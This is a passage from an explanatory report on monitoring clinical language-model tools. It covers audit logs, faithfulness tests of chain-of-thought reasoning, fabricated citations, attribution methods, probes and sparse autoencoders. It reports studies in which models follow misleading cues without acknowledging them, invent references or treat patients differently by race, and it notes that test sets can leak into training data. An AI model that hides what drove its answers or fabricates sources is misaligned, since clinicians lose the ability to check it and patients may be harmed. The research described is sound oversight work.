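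The AMA doesn't oppose all autonomy. In *AMA*, an article for Becker's Hospital Review, Bruce (2026) describes the association's October framework, which requires evidence before agents are given clinical authority. This is consistent with the policy on licences if "authority" means permission to do particular tasks while a physician or organisation remains responsible. The section on responsibility covers who pays when such a system causes harm.

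Patients seem to want a clinician to have the final say. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which more than half of American adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. The condition is ambiguous, and some respondents may have had much closer supervision in mind than in the third phase of Utah's pilot, when a physician could override renewals but would never see most of them.

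### Monitoring after release

An audit log lets investigators reconstruct what happened. For each output, a useful log records the time, the model version, the instructions and patient data the model received, the text it produced, and what the clinician or patient did next. In the anticoagulant case, a log would have shown that the instruction to restart the drug was in the notes but missing from the draft. But a log doesn't detect errors, and nobody would have checked this one until someone suspected the summary. It also can't record what happens when staff paste notes into a chatbot that the hospital doesn't know about.

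Sampled review can find errors before anyone complains. In the version the FDA is considering, independent clinicians would check real inputs and outputs against criteria set in advance. As the earlier calculations showed, a sample must be very large to rule out rare errors. Reviewers also usually judge an output from the information available at the time, so they could approve a renewal that harms the patient two months later. They would have to read the full notes to find omissions in summaries, which makes a large sample expensive.

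Repeat testing can show whether a product has got worse. Wilson Sonsini explains that developers would rerun their tests on a schedule and after events such as a change to the underlying model. However, the model supplier may make such a change without telling the developer. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help, and Innolitics proposes running a fixed set of cases every night to catch unannounced changes. A fixed set gives a clear comparison but only covers the problems its designers thought of. If the cases are public, they may also end up in a model's training data, and the model could then score well without having improved.

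A product can get worse even if the model stays the same, for example when a hospital changes the format of its records or starts treating a different group of patients. The FDA therefore also suggests watching for shifts in the data a product receives. A shift is only a warning, since performance may not have changed. Watching for shifts also would not detect a mistake the model has made since its first day.

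Incident reports can reveal harm that tests didn't anticipate, but only if someone recognises it. Doctronic must report complaints and any adverse outcome of a renewal that it "becomes aware" of. If a patient collapses and goes to hospital, the staff may not know that a chatbot renewed the drug, and may have no reason to contact the company. The stroke in the anticoagulant case would be even harder to trace, because strokes are common in people with atrial fibrillation and the family doctor thought the hospital had stopped the drug on purpose. A low number of reports can therefore mean either that a product is safe or that nobody has noticed the harm. To tell the difference, a health service could link logs to later hospital admissions and deaths, then compare patients who used the product with similar patients who did not.

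It is also unsettled who should do this work. The FDA has invited comments on how to divide it among manufacturers, clinicians, healthcare institutions, professional societies and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Manufacturers have the best access to the software but a commercial reason not to look hard for problems. Hospitals see what happens to patients, but many lack the staff to investigate. The FDA asks whether supervisory AI agents could do some of the monitoring, but someone would have to test those agents too, and they could have the same weaknesses as the models they monitor.

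### Monitoring shared capabilities

A hospital with dozens of uses for one language model may struggle to monitor each separately. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose grouping uses by the capability they share, such as summarising, extracting information or translating. They argue that older monitoring methods suit models trained for one task on one group of patients, which tend to get worse as the patient population changes. A general model's problems are more likely to come from its instructions, outdated knowledge or the way staff use it, and the same weakness can affect many tasks.

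Their example is a hospital that uses a model for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Each task produces too few reports of missing information to suggest a pattern. Combined, the reports show that the model leaves information out when the input is too long, so the hospital can shorten the input for all three tasks.

An example with invented numbers shows why combining reports helps and when it doesn't. Suppose each task normally produces 4 reports of missing information a month, and the reports arrive independently.

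| What happens in one month | How often chance alone would produce a count at least this high |
|---|---|
| One task has 7 reports, viewed separately | About 1 month in 9 |
| All three tasks have 7, for a total of 21 | About 1 month in 86 |
| One task has 9 reports, viewed separately | About 1 month in 47 |
| One task has 9 and the others 4 each, for a total of 17 | About 1 month in 10 |

Combining the tasks makes a fault they share easier to see but can hide a fault in just one of them, so a hospital needs to look at the tasks both together and separately. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring and human oversight. They also acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities or settled thresholds for raising an alarm. Their article is a proposal with a hypothetical example, so it doesn't show that the method finds more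 errors in practice.

To keep the work manageable, they suggest that automated checks, including other language models, screen outputs frequently and that people review the flagged ones. This would miss any error that the automated checks pass, including many omissions. They also want hospitals to share their findings, because many use the same underlying models. Sharing would require common standards for logs, and they point to a proposed one called MedLog.

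Finding a fault is useful only if the hospital can act on it. Kellogg and colleagues recommend naming someone to trace the cause, which may be a poor prompt or a gap in staff training rather than the model. They also recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI. Otherwise, a hospital that discovers a dangerous fault may be unable to switch the model off, because too few staff can still do the work without it.

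## Reasoning and citations written by the model

A clinician who doubts a language model's output can read the reasoning it wrote or open the sources it cited. The model generates both the reasoning and the citations, so neither necessarily shows how it reached its output. In tests on medical questions, models often followed a misleading cue and then gave an explanation that didn't mention it. Citations are more useful to a reviewer because the reviewer can check them, but even a real source may not support the sentence that cites it. Checking citations also may not reveal facts the model left out.

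### How a model writes its reasoning

Models answer many questions more accurately if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Some do this only when asked. Newer "reasoning models" do it by default, producing a long reasoning trace and then a shorter response. Clinicians will usually see only the response because, as Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) note in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, the leading suppliers withhold the full trace.

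The model generates each token from the text before it, so a written reasoning step can influence the answer that follows. But the prompt also influences the answer directly, through calculations that never appear as words. Suppose a referral letter describes a patient's pneumonia as "probably viral". Those two words may make the model more likely to diagnose viral pneumonia, even if it writes only about her mild fever and normal oxygen level. The diagnosis then appears to be based on those findings, even if the model would have answered differently without the words "probably viral".

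A plausible explanation only has to sound convincing, whereas a faithful one reports what actually produced the output. An explanation can be medically correct and still be unfaithful. Training does little to prevent this, because engineers reward right answers and text that people prefer but don't normally compare an explanation with the calculations behind it.

### Testing the reasoning with a misleading hint

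Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of faithfulness in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they found that suggestions in a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. The version that most later studies use has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option C.
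3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggested.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue:

$$F = \frac{\text{switched answers that acknowledge the cue}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

Suppose a researcher asks 400 questions and the cue changes 100 of the model's answers. If 25 of those 100 explanations mention the cue, the model is 25% faithful by this test. The other 300 questions don't count, so the score doesn't measure how often the cue changes the model's answers. A model that changed only four answers and mentioned the cue in one of those explanations would also score 25%.

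In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models write long traces. Models that don't may score even lower, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often.

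Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% by model. It acknowledged using a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but following the model's own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. The difference may be due to Young's more explicit hints, any changes to the model between the studies, and the different ways the two studies judged acknowledgement. Judging the same cases by a second method raised Young's overall score from 69.7% to 82.6%, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

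Young also searched the traces and the final responses separately for words that referred to the hint. About 87.5% of traces contained such words, compared with 28.6% of responses. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Clinicians are less likely to see the traces than the responses, even though the traces reveal the hint more often.

### Hint tests on medical questions

*MedOmni-45°* (2025) was an early medical benchmark that scored whether models' reasoning acknowledged misleading hints. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results as showing that no model combined high performance with safety.

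They then tested three commercial models on 100 exam questions, adding a line that named an option as correct. When the line named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose it in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini Pro 2.5 in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint 51% of the time, and the other two models' almost never did. It is not very surprising that models trained to follow instructions accepted such a direct statement. Their failure to mention it is more worrying, because a clinician reading the explanation would think the answer came from the patient's symptoms.

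Linzmayer and Elhadad compared two kinds of cue on a much larger set of 8,627 questions. One was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and the other was only an assertion that the wrong answer was right.

| Model | Chose the wrong answer after a fabricated claim | Chose the wrong answer after a bare assertion | Response didn't mention the claim | Response didn't mention the assertion |
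|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The last two columns come from a subset of 1,153 questions and include responses in which the model resisted the cue, so they aren't scores on the test described above. They show that the more effective cue was also less visible in the responses. GPT-5.4 had adopted the wrong answer in 61% of the responses that didn't mention a bare assertion in the prompt, but in only 2% of those that didn't mention a fabricated claim. When a response mentions neither, a reviewer who doesn't know what the prompt contained can't tell which of these rates applies.

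The cue's apparent source also mattered. A bare assertion moved GPT-5.4 towards the wrong answer by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when it was attributed to the patient. Hospital records contain many statements by authorities. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that clinicians sometimes copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it looks like established history. A model could follow such a note and present its answer as a fresh assessment, though the study didn't test this, since it used one artificial sentence at the end of each question.

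The same study tested whether a second, weaker model could spot answers that a cue had corrupted. Given GPT-OSS-120B's trace and a description of typical warning signs, the second model caught 78% of the corrupted answers while wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones. When it could read only the response, it caught at most 32%. Those figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the description after studying the same data. False alarms would also be a problem. If one answer in 100 were corrupted, a hospital checking 10,000 answers would get 78 correct flags and 495 false ones. The hospital would also need the trace, which most leading suppliers don't provide.

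### Removing the evidence that a model cites

Another way to test an explanation is to remove something it relies on and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the passage behind each reasoning step, one at a time. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends this design as a template for clinical tests.

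The FDA wants clinicians to be able to see which variables most influenced a recommendation, and a language model can produce such a list on request. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested whether these lists are accurate. Six models answered 150 exam questions and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question and asked again, and the answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. In one case, a model cited a newborn's facial features and heart defect, but only removing the heart defect changed its answer.

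These low percentages don't mean the models ignored everything else they cited. Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on her chest X-ray, and any two of these are enough to suggest pneumonia. Removing any one of them would leave the diagnosis unchanged, even if the model used all three.

The test can also err in the other direction by counting a random change of answer as an effect of the missing concept. Removing a concept changed the answer more often when the model had been wrong (39.8%) than when it had been right (21.2%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. The models' answers may also have been less stable on the questions they got wrong. One of the six models gave a consistent answer only 73% of the time even when the question was unchanged.

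In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details instead of removing them, and checked both the reasoning and the answer. One question was about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute illness and gave the same answer. Across the models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits affected neither the reasoning nor the answer.

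Keeping the original answer was often reasonable, since two physicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged it still defensible in 98.5% of them. Reasoning that doesn't reflect the edited detail is harder to excuse. However, most of the models were small and about two years old, and a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 did better, at 51%.

### What the tests leave open

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint is not always unfaithful, because any short explanation leaves out most of what influenced an answer. They tested this by having small models answer the same question repeatedly. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned a professor's hint rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting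 or data labels. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations may matter more to researchers than to clinicians, who normally see one explanation and would not learn of a hint mentioned only in another attempt.

Written reasoning can also carry a cue's influence without naming it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which the small DeepSeek model had followed a cue without mentioning it. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the cue, and let the model finish. The more of the original trace the model received, the more often it gave the wrong answer, so the written steps were contributing to the error. In the typical trace, the chance of the wrong answer reached 50% about a third of the way through when the cue was a fabricated claim, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion.

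The hint test covers only influences that a researcher thought to insert, so a model that always mentions a professor's hint might still not mention that a patient's race or an outdated guideline affected its answer. All of these medical studies also used exam questions with fixed options, so they don't show how faithfully a model explains a treatment plan based on hundreds of pages of notes.

### Why unfaithful reasoning can still help

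A reader can check an argument without knowing how its author thought of it. The physician in the apixaban example could confirm the dose from the patient's details and the drug's labelling, even if the model's explanation was unfaithful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that step-by-step explanations helped physicians judge whether a model's output was correct, perhaps because they could check the argument themselves.

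Checking each step of a model's written reasoning works less well when the conclusion depends on weighing evidence. A model influenced by the words "probably viral" could list every finding that fits a viral infection and leave out the one that doesn't. Each step would be true, and a reader who checked only those steps would accept a wrong diagnosis. Clinicians can check the facts in written reasoning and look for omissions, as they would with a colleague's argument, but they shouldn't treat it as a record of how the model decided.

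### How a model comes to cite a source

A model with no access to documents writes a reference by producing a probable author, title and journal, and the cited paper may not exist. Retrieval reduces this problem by finding documents before the model answers. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a common set-up, in which software splits the sources into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer and can indicate which passage supports each sentence.

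The search may find the wrong passage, and the model may overstate a relevant one or attach it to the wrong sentence. The model also writes the citations, so even a correct citation doesn't prove that the model based the statement on that passage. This uncertainty matters less for citations than for reasoning, because a source that supports a statement justifies it however the model arrived at it.

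Suppose a model writes that a patient can restart an anticoagulant the day after a procedure, and cites a guideline. The guideline may not exist, or it may recommend waiting two days. Or it may recommend restarting the next day, but only after procedures less invasive than this patient's. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates these problems by asking whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the decision. It argues that a list of references often shows only that the sources exist, and not always reliably.

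### Whether the source exists

Rates of fabricated references vary greatly and may depend on the subject. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested models without retrieval on ten topics in intensive care for brain injuries and diseases, and found more fabrications on some topics than on others. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the ordinary public version of that chatbot on orthopaedic guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were fabrications. Fewer than half of all the references were correct in every detail, such as the authors, year and page numbers, though a wrong page number does much less harm than an invented trial.

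Some products now almost never fabricate references. *Trust, truth and transparency* examined surgical information from nine models and found no fabricated references from five of them, while Grok 3 invented 34% of its references. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search product, whereas 13 of DeepSeek's 39 were fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 citations mentioned guidelines too vaguely for anyone to look them up, a problem that a count of fabrications would miss.

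The number of references requested also matters. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no fabricated references in cardiology in response to requests for up to ten. In response to requests for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten, all after the eleventh reference. A clinician who asks for every relevant study may therefore get more fabricated references than one who asks for the best five.

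### Whether the source supports the claim

In 2025, Stanford researchers published SourceCheckup, which tested whether the sources that language models cite support their medical statements. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an earlier version that put 1,200 questions to five models. Software split each response into statements, and a language model compared each statement with the response's cited sources, making more than 40,000 comparisons. The checking model agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the study found that working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models that used retrieval.

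*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of models that search the web, cites research in which up to 90% of medical responses were not fully supported by their sources. One unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail this test, so the share of unsupported statements can be much lower. For example, if every response contained ten statements and each had a one-in-five chance of lacking support, independent of the others, about 89% of responses would fail. A clinician would still need to know which statements to distrust.

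*Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 performed at expert level on an orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented their source. The problem affected right and wrong answers alike. The combined figure doesn't show how many references were fabricated and how many misrepresented a real source. A clinician can identify a fabricated article with a quick search, but has to read a real one to find out that it doesn't say what the model claims.

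Exact quotations make this reading faster. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) has models support each claim with a quotation from the cited source, then checks the quotation in two stages. Ordinary software first establishes with near certainty whether the quoted words appear in the source. A language model then assesses whether the quotation fully supports the claim. The second stage is necessary because a genuine quotation can mislead. The words "restart the anticoagulant" appear in the sentence "Do not restart the anticoagulant until the bleeding has stopped", but they don't support restarting it now.

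### Links from a summary to the patient's record

Software can link each sentence of a summary to the patient's notes in the same way. Here is a shortened record for the woman in the anticoagulant case:

1. Day 1: Pneumonia in right lung. Start antibiotics.
2. Day 1: Takes an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation.
3. Day 3: Stop anticoagulant before tomorrow's drainage.
4. Day 4: Drained 600 ml of fluid. No bleeding.
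5. Day 4: Restart anticoagulant two days after drainage.
6. Day 5: Well. Home today. Repeat X-ray in six weeks.

Suppose the model's draft contains four sentences, two of them false.

| Sentence in the draft | Linked line | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| She had pneumonia in her right lung and received antibiotics. | 1 | The line supports the sentence |
| The team drained 600 ml of fluid without bleeding. | 4 | The line supports the sentence |
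| She needs a repeat X-ray in two weeks. | 6 | The line says six weeks |
| A scan of her heart was normal. | None | Nothing in the record mentions a scan |

The reviewer can find both false statements in under a minute by following three links and noticing that the fourth sentence has none. But the draft also omits the instruction to restart the anticoagulant, and no link leads to line 5, where it appears. The reviewer might see it when checking line 4, although in a real record the two lines could be many pages apart.

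Links can also give false reassurance when the record is wrong. If line 1 named the wrong lung, a reviewer who followed the link would see that the draft matched the record. To find the error, the reviewer would need to look at the X-ray or its report, and nothing in the draft would prompt them to do so.

To look for omissions, software can use the links in reverse and highlight the lines of the record that no sentence in the draft links to. In this example it would highlight lines 2, 3 and 5, which all concern the anticoagulant. This works well for six lines, but if each sentence of a twenty-sentence summary linked to two different sentences in a record of 580, 540 would be left over, and most of them would belong outside the summary. The software would have to rank these by importance, as in Lin and colleagues' list of possible omissions, and a reviewer would depend on the ranking to put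 line 5 near the top.

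## Methods that examine the model's inputs and internal workings

Researchers have looked for ways to study a model without relying on its written reasoning and citations, because these are part of its output. They can measure how much each part of the input affected the output, examine the numbers inside the model, or build a system whose steps people can inspect. For clinicians, the most promising option is a system in which the language model only extracts facts from a note, because they can check each fact. Most of the other methods suit developers and auditors, who can run many tests and may have access to the model's internals.

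### Attention weights

When a language model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight and combines their information. These attention weights add up to 1, so they appear to show how much each token contributed to the output. If "metformin" has a weight of 0.6 when a model predicts diabetes, software could highlight that word as the main reason.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea on an older type of language-processing model. Two of their tasks used hospital discharge summaries, one to recognise diabetes and the other to tell acute from chronic anaemia. They ranked the words in each text by attention weight and by how much the output changed when they removed the word. On the discharge summaries, the two rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.4. They could also often find a very different set of weights that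 produced almost the same output. Summaries that the model classed as diabetic were an exception, perhaps because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each document, so no trained model would have produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained models to produce different weights, then tested the weights in a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. For diabetes, the simpler model's F1 score was 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal weights, so the original weights contained useful information. For anaemia, the original and alternative weights worked equally well. They concluded that attention can provide one of several possible explanations. *The elephant in the interpretability room*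 (2020) argued that researchers who want to know which words mattered should instead use methods designed to measure that.

Attention may be more useful for tracing a sentence to its source. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, averaged attention weights across the whole model and linked each sentence of a summary to the source sentences that received the most attention. The links had an F1 score of over 0.92 for radiology reports and 0.88 for conversations between doctors and patients.

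The same weights can help find fabrications, because a sentence that draws on no particular part of the source may be invented. With a medically tuned model, withholding the 20% of output with the weakest links to the source raised the share of supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. In 100 sentences, the 20 withheld would include about 16 of the 38 unsupported ones, leaving 22 among the 80 shown. With a general-purpose model, the method was only slightly better than chance at telling supported sentences from unsupported ones.

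### Dividing a score among words

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of stroke from a note that may contain "atrial fibrillation" (phrase A), "anticoagulant stopped" (phrase B), both or neither. The score is 0.1 with neither phrase, 0.5 with only A, 0.2 with only B, and 0.9 with both. The two phrases together raise the score by 0.8, and an attribution method divides that rise between them.

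Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by adding the phrases in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. If A comes first, it adds 0.4 and B then adds another 0.4. If B comes first, it adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.7. A therefore receives (0.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.55, and B receives (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25. The general formula for phrase *i* is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

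*N* is the full set of *n* phrases, *S* is any group of them that excludes *i*, and *v* is the model's score when only that group is present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the phrases in *S* come before *i*. Twenty phrases have more than a million possible combinations, so the usual software, SHAP, often estimates the values from a sample of them.

Integrated gradients usually needs fewer calculations. A gradient measures how quickly the score changes when one input number changes slightly. The method starts from a neutral baseline *x*′, such as a blank in place of each word, and moves gradually to the real input *x*, adding up the gradients along the way:

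$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*F* is the model's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real note. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the software adds up the results for each word's numbers. In the stroke example, let *a* and *b* run from 0 (phrase absent) to 1 (phrase present), and suppose the score is 0.1 + 0.4*a* + 0.1*b* + 0.3*ab*. The gradient for A is 0.4 + 0.3*b*, which averages 0.55 along the path, and the gradient for B averages 0.25. These averages match the Shapley values, but the two methods can give different results for more complicated models. Both also depend on what counts as an absent word.

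The attributions add up correctly but don't show how the phrases interact. In the example, 0.3 of the rise occurs only when both phrases are present, and each method splits that amount equally between them. A clinician who saw 0.25 beside "anticoagulant stopped" might expect the score to fall from 0.9 to 0.65 without that phrase, but it would fall to 0.5.

SHAP values can also be hard to use. In a test of a clinical system, *NEURON* (2026) found that the values added up to the model's score almost exactly but rated only 0.27 on a measure of whether the explanation made sense to people. A narrative that a language model wrote from the same values rated 0.79. The narrative is easier to read, but a clinician again has to trust generated text.

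Integrated gradients and Shapley values both need a single number to explain. A risk score is already a number, but for a discharge summary a developer would have to choose one, such as the probability of a particular word. Integrated gradients also requires access to the model's internals, which suppliers of commercial models rarely give, while Shapley values need only the scores. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) found that integrated gradients worked well on models that analyse series of measurements and do not generate text, but that combining gradients with attention was about 15 times faster and similarly faithful.

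### Changing one fact in the input

An auditor can also change one fact in a note and see whether the output changes. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, swaps a patient's sex and first name while keeping the symptoms, vital signs, history and medication the same. It excludes conditions such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, where the swap would be implausible. *DeVisE* (2025) changes vital signs as well as demographic details in admission notes, so it can also test whether a model responds to a change that should affect the output, such as a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

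Some audits have found large differences between patient groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different sociodemographic details for the patient. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. These patterns appeared in all nine models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* evaluated three Chinese models and found that one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

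In these tests, a different answer isn't necessarily caused by the demographic change, because a model may change its answer after any edit, or even when nothing changes. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* argues that if two otherwise identical cases receive different diagnoses, the demographic change did cause the difference, though the test can't show why. But in *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam cases, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to demographics and writing style. After they allowed for the effect of rewording, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant.

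A model can be biased even if changing the patient's gender alters its answers no more often than paraphrasing does, because the direction of the changes also matters. Paraphrasing may raise the urgency rating of some cases and lower that of others, in which case the changes may cancel out. But if changing men to women nearly always lowers the rating, women are at a disadvantage. An audit therefore needs to measure both how often the output changes and in which direction.

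Young and Matthews (2026) used such controls in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, which tested 17 models in 24 configurations. They stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name, using two names for each group so that one unusual name could not determine the result. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Pain severity ratings differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and the first of the two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

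The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. The same white male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. This doesn't contradict the findings of Omar and colleagues, who tested different decisions and a wider range of patient characteristics. A hospital should therefore test the product it uses on the decisions that product will support. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require many cases and repeated runs. One rerun at the bedside reveals little about why a patient received a particular answer.

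### Probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a concept from them. Researchers give it activations from labelled cases, and it learns a weight for each number. A common type calculates:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

*h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the concept is present.

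Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained probes to recognise dangers such as drug interactions and suicide risk in 400 cases. Given a random dangerous case and a random harmless one, the best probe ranked the dangerous case higher about 98% of the time. In its written answers, the model itself, Qwen 2.5 7B, appeared to detect only 45% of the dangers, but a better method of reading those answers raised the figure to 73%.

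Basu and colleagues describe the gap as one between the model's knowledge and its actions. But the probe's task may have been easier than it seems, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients' records. A probe that learned only to distinguish physicians' writing from real messages would still have correctly ranked about 83% of pairs of one dangerous and one harmless case.

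A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Researchers test for this by steering, which means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Basu and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations for dangers the model had detected and those it had missed, then added this difference to the activations while the model wrote its answer. At moderate strength, steering corrected 5 missed dangers and lost 5 correct detections. At high strength, it corrected 19 of 79 missed dangers and lost 4 of 65 correct detections.

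Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate alarm that sends risky cases to a person. This avoids having to correct the model, and staff would not have to understand the activations. But the study included only 12 dangerous cases from real records, so a hospital would need to test the alarm on many more before relying on it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for a concept that researchers have chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder can reveal concepts they didn't think to look for. It rewrites a list of activations as a longer list of "features", most of which are zero, and then uses the features to rebuild the original list. In Basu and colleagues' study, for example, it turned 3,584 activations into 16,384 features. *LangFIR* (2026) sets out the standard design, which engineers can train by minimising:

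$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

Here *x* is the original list of activations, *x̂* is the rebuilt version, and *f* is the list of non-negative features. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises too much feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. The aim is to describe each piece of text with a few features that people can recognise.

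People or software then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it, and the names can be wrong. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

Ahsan and Wallace also found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that responded to "African American" and to mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. When they strengthened it, the share of patients the models classified as likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients had little effect. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason. This is good evidence that the feature could influence a clinical judgement,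 and that reading the explanations would not have revealed its influence.

Removing bias in this way was less successful. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Switching off the feature reduced this to 46%, and telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. But in more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from a hospital note, switching off all the race-related features they had identified changed the model's preference for "yes" or "no" by less than 3%. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial gap in four of five tests.

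In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for features that matched 17 broad groups of diagnoses, such as circulatory disease. They used the billing codes on discharge summaries as labels and found matching features in all 11 models they tested. Steering towards the correct group raised the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the five Qwen models. It added less than 2 points in the six Gemma models, and the confidence interval included zero for two of those.

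When three models wrote their own diagnoses, steering produced one or two more correct answers per 100 cases. However, the researchers already knew which group was right and steered the models towards it. A hospital could choose the group based on the patient's department, but a patient on a heart ward may have pneumonia, and steering towards the wrong group made the answers worse.

Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with dangerous cases and set the 20 strongest to the levels typical of correct detections. This corrected no missed dangers and lost no correct detections. Their autoencoder may have been poor, since they trained it on only 400 cases and it was not very sparse, with about 1,455 features active for each token. The result is therefore weak evidence against the method in general, but it shows that a feature can be associated with a concept without offering a way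 to control the output.

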